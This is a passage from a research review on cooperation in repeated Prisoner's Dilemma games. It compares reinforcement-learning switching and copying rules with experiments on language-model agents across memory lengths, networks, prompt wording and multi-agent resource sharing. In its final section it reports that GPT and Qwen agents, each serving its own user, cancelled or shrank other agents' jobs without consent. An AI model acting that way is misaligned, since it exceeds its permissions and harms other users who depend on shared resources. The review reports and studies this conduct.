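The switching rule is stable for these learners only if the discount factor γ > (T−R)/(R−P). (The paper later prints T−P in the numerator, which would rule out stability in every Prisoner's Dilemma.) With the standard payoffs, (T−R)/(R−P) equals 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The same equality, T−R = R−P, let a permanent defector match switching agents in repeated pairs.

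Self-play also guarantees that two defectors who are not exploring switch to cooperation together, because both players read the same table. Switching agents on an asynchronous lattice could not do this. Bertrand and colleagues say that their proof depends on this joint switch. They add that separate learners still cooperate most of the time in the simulations of *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2022), where players move between several strategies but use the switching rule most.

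## Language-model agents in the same dilemmas

Unlike a Q-learner, whose stored values change as it plays, a language model normally keeps the same parameters throughout a game. It therefore knows about earlier rounds only from its prompt, and the experimenter decides how much history to include. An agent shown only the last round has about as much information as one of Fort's switching agents, which react to their latest payoff, and an agent shown no history has less. Experiments of either kind in large populations are rare, and the best one used 625 agents on a lattice.

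### Play with no history

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, paired two copies of the same model for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the prompt showed, from none to 80. The payoffs were R = 200, T = 300 and P = 100, and the average rewards in the paper fit S = −100. Seven models played, both with and without written reasoning before each choice. They cooperated this often:

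| Model | No history, no reasoning | No history, reasoning | One round, reasoning | 80 rounds, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.9% | 2.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 36.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% | 37.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.8% | 42.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.0% | 47.4% | 99.1% | 20.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100% | 54.4% | 100% | 100% |
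| Mistral-7B | 100% | 81.7% | 100% | 85.3% |

The no-history columns come close to one-shot play, since no round could affect the next. But the prompt still described a repeated game with the same partner and a 99% chance of another round after each one, and it included an instruction to maximise the long-run total. An agent that believes this has a reason to cooperate that it would not have if it were playing strangers.

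Showing one past round raised cooperation to at least 99% in every model. In this setting, six of the seven models always cooperated on their first move, before they had seen their partner do anything. Their average reward was exactly 200.00, and a single defection in the first round would have changed that figure, because the first round has about 1% of the weight in the average. Gemma-3-12B also cooperated on its first move, although it almost always defected when it was shown no past rounds. These results count against Liu and colleagues' explanation that short histories help through reciprocity, because agents can treat recent actions as evidence of a partner's intentions.

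Something else in the prompt must have changed their behaviour. The prompt states how many past rounds the agent can see, and an agent that can see none may have assumed that its partner could not see any either.

The "memory curse" of the title is a fall in cooperation as the history grows longer. It happened in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it affected only GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B.

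### New partners every round

*The Memory Curse* kept partners together, while *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared fixed partners with shuffled ones. People cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones. When partners were shuffled, the models' cooperation rates changed little or rose. Gemma's rate fell the most, from 93% to 88%. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%.

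The switching rule leads to full cooperation in fixed pairs but only one-half cooperation in a large mixed population, a fall like the one in humans. These models therefore do not seem to follow the rule, and their cooperation does not seem to depend on meeting the same partner again.

### A lattice of 625 agents

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues repeated the large human lattice experiment with language models. They tried nine open-weight models and did most of the work with Llama 4 (llama4:16x17b), which came closest to the human average. Each agent chose one action for all four of its neighbours. The payoffs were R = 7, S = 0, T = 10 and P = 0, so this is again the weak dilemma.

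From the second round on, the prompt listed only the previous round's actions and payoffs for the agent and its neighbours. The agents were therefore close to memoryless, and they had the information needed for both switching and copying. The researchers also told the agents in the instructions that their neighbours were human, and say this substantially affected the agents' behaviour.

As a control, the researchers rewired the links at random every round. If the lattice itself helps cooperators, cooperation should be higher with fixed links. On the lattice, cooperation was 29.1% with fixed links and 23.8% with rewired ones. But on an irregular network of 604 agents, it was lower with fixed links, at 31.4% compared with 36.1%. These figures come from single runs, so the evidence that network structure helps cooperators is weak.

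The lattice models make different predictions for these payoffs. Amaral and colleagues' noisy copying agents stopped cooperating when T reached 1.04 times R, and here T is 1.43 times R. Cooperation would do better under strict copying, because a cooperator on the straight edge of a cooperating cluster earns 21, while the defector facing it earns 10.

The switching rule predicts a specific level of cooperation. The mean payoff is 4.25 per neighbour, or 17 in total. A cooperator earns that much only if at least three neighbours cooperate, and a defector only if at least two do. Fort and Viola's automaton has the same conditions for τ below 3, where cooperation settled at 48.5% with synchronous updating. With random partners, the same rule makes cooperation alternate between about 33% and 43%. Llama 4 cooperated less than the rule predicts both on the lattice and with random partners, and the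 lattice increased its cooperation by about half as much.

### Switching, copying or neither

A better test is to look at what an agent does after each payoff. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) does this for several simple rules, by checking whether a transcript matches what each rule would have played. With the copying rule added, the predictions are:

| Last payoff | Switching | Copying | Tit-for-tat |
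|---|---|---|---|
| R | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| S | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| T | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| P | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

Switching and copying differ only in their response to mutual defection. An agent that has earned R in every round fits all three columns, as well as unconditional cooperation. The fully cooperative models in *The Memory Curse* are in this position, so their high cooperation rates do not identify the rule they follow. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes win-stay lose-shift as one of 13 fixed opponents, which tests how models play against the rule rather than whether they follow it.

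None of these experiments reports how often a model cooperates after each of the four payoffs in a randomly mixed population. The closest measurement comes from Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, who recorded how agents responded to their own last action and to the share of neighbours who had cooperated. They also report how often agents repeated an action, which allows a rough calculation. When cooperation is steady, as many agents start cooperating in a round as stop, so each group makes up half of all changes:

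| Network | Players | Cooperate overall | Cooperate after cooperating | Cooperate after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | People | 37% | 51% | 28% |
| Lattice, fixed | Llama 4 | 29% | 28% | 30% |
| Lattice, rewired | People | 29% | 53% | 19% |
| Lattice, rewired | Llama 4 | 24% | 18% | 26% |
| Irregular, fixed | People | 41% | 53% | 32% |
| Irregular, fixed | Llama 4 | 31% | 37% | 29% |
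| Irregular, rewired | People | 32% | 52% | 23% |
| Irregular, rewired | Llama 4 | 36% | 42% | 33% |

People were much more likely to cooperate if they had cooperated in the previous round, but for Llama 4 on the fixed lattice, its own previous action made almost no difference.

Results on the rewired lattice suggest that Llama 4 follows neither rule. This lattice allows the clearest comparison because neighbours there are close to random draws. If 23.8% of neighbours cooperate, switching agents would cooperate again after only 4% of their cooperative moves and would turn to cooperation after 76% of their defections. Llama 4 did so after 18% and 26%, respectively. Copying doesn't fit either, because with random partners it would have eliminated cooperation.

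The averages don't show how agents reacted to different neighbourhoods. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that Llama 4 often responded more steeply than people to the number of cooperating neighbours. On the fixed lattice, its response after a defection had the opposite slope to that of people. A switching agent that has defected should cooperate less the more its neighbours cooperated, because it earned more. The researchers did not fit a switching or copying rule to these responses.

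### Other networks

Two smaller experiments gave agents more information. In *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025), 50 agents running Llama-3.2-3B played with the standard payoffs, and each chose a separate action for each neighbour. An agent's prompt contained one of 16 personality descriptions, its past games with that neighbour, the neighbour's personality type and the share of its neighbours who had cooperated in the last round.

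After 20 rounds, both agents cooperated on 47.8% of links in a regular network, where each agent has four neighbours, and on 36.7% of links in a small-world network with half its links rewired. The average incomes imply that about 67% of individual actions were cooperative in the regular network and 58% in the small-world network.

The network data do not support Qiu's conclusion that tightly knit neighbourhoods protect cooperators on a regular lattice and that long-distance links expose them. The clustering coefficient measures how often two neighbours of an agent are also neighbours of each other. It was 0.09 on the regular network, compared with 0.5 for a ring in which each agent plays the two nearest agents on either side. The regular network was therefore probably a random one in which every agent had four links. A small-world network with fewer rewired links had a much higher coefficient,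 0.34, but slightly less cooperation, 0.456.

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026; presented at a workshop in October 2025), Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues had eight agents play 16 rounds on a network. A cooperator paid 5 cents per neighbour to give that neighbour 10 cents, which makes every link a Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt showed the neighbours' last actions, and agents could add or drop links between rounds. With two agents from each of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi 3 mini, cooperation was 66% on a small-world network, 70% on a scale-free one and 76% on a random one.

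The small-world network was the most clustered and had the least cooperation, but this does not necessarily contradict the lattice models, because that network was close to full mixing. Its agents started with an average of 6.25 neighbours out of a possible seven in a group of eight, while agents on the random network started with only 2.5.

The budget may also have affected cooperation. Agents started with one dollar and had to defect when they could not afford to cooperate. An agent that cooperated with six neighbours and got nothing back would run out of money after three rounds. Neither experiment therefore isolates the effect of a lattice on cooperation.

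### Wording and shared choices

In the switching and copying models, agents respond only to payoffs. Language models also respond to how the prompt describes the game. Fardnia and colleagues found 65% cooperation with a neutral prompt and 93% with an instruction to maximise society's wealth. Instructing agents to maximise their own wealth also raised cooperation, to 89%, without changing any payoff.

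In Qiu's experiment, removing the sentence about how many neighbours had cooperated cut cooperation from about 45% to about 25%, while removing the record of past games with a neighbour made little difference. The sentence does not change an agent's payoffs, so the agents seem to have treated it as information about what was normal.

A fixed rule also describes Gemma-3-12B poorly, because asking it to reason first can cut its cooperation rate from 99.9% to 2.7%. Elsewhere in this report, the models keep the same rule for given payoffs, regardless of how the game is described.

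Mean-field calculations also assume that agents choose independently. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows why this assumption can fail. Groups of nine agents requested one of two resources. In one condition, all nine prompts in a group contained the same number, and in the other, each contained a different number. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were assigned to groups.

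Agents using the model Sol chose resource A 160 times out of 216 when they shared a number and 158 times when they did not. But groups with different numbers completed an average of 7.25 of eight jobs, compared with 5.12 for groups with a shared number. Agents with the same prompt tended to make the same choice, so the average choice did not determine how many jobs a group completed.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a similar effect in a traffic game. A shared warning led agents to keep avoiding a road, which made the whole group worse off. The researchers attribute this to similar models receiving the same information.

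Such correlation would change the result of Fort's calculation, in which only mixed pairs reduce the number of cooperators. If partners always chose alike, there would be no mixed pairs, and cooperation could only rise as pairs of defectors switched to cooperating. With half the agents cooperating, average income would be 2 instead of 2.25, because agents in half the pairs would earn 3 each and those in the other half 1 each.

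However, language models fit the simple models better than people do in one respect. Fort's agents are identical by design, and the Llama 4 agents were nearly identical. On the lattice, their individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.069, compared with 0.170 for people. If every agent had cooperated with the same probability of 0.291 in each of 52 rounds, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of 0.063.

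### One agent per user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a more practical problem. Several people share a limited resource, and either one agent acts for all of them (a coordinator) or each has their own agent. The researchers built 77 scenarios across four settings. They tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Qwen3.8-max, though not every model in every setting. In three of the settings, the two Claude models achieved these shares of the best possible result, with agents in the teams able to message each other:

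| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Four programmers share a queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Patients need urgent slots in a full clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings. Coordinators met a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did.

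These results look like a social dilemma, in which agents that each serve their own user leave the group worse off. But unlike a pairwise Prisoner's Dilemma, these settings have no payoff table and don't limit agents to two fixed actions. Agents can send messages, edit shared records and sometimes cancel each other's work. A coordinator sees every user's request, while a team's information starts out divided among its agents, so comparing the two changes what agents know as well as whom they serve.

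Much of the failure came from inaction or missing information rather than defection in the ordinary sense. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it committed.

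The closest behavior to defection was cancelling or shrinking another agent's job without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did it. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, by contrast, each defection lowers the pair's total payoff.

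The remedies also suggest that selfishness was not the only problem. In the code queue, Opus 5 agents did better than their coordinator once they all knew the order of priority. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending a call raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator scored 84.3%, but it had not received those instructions, so the comparison does not show that teams are better. The teams' improvement does show that agents serving separate users can do well without any change in whom they serve. Paliskara and colleagues caution that people cannot count on having a team lead or added guidance in workspaces that nobody designed as a whole.
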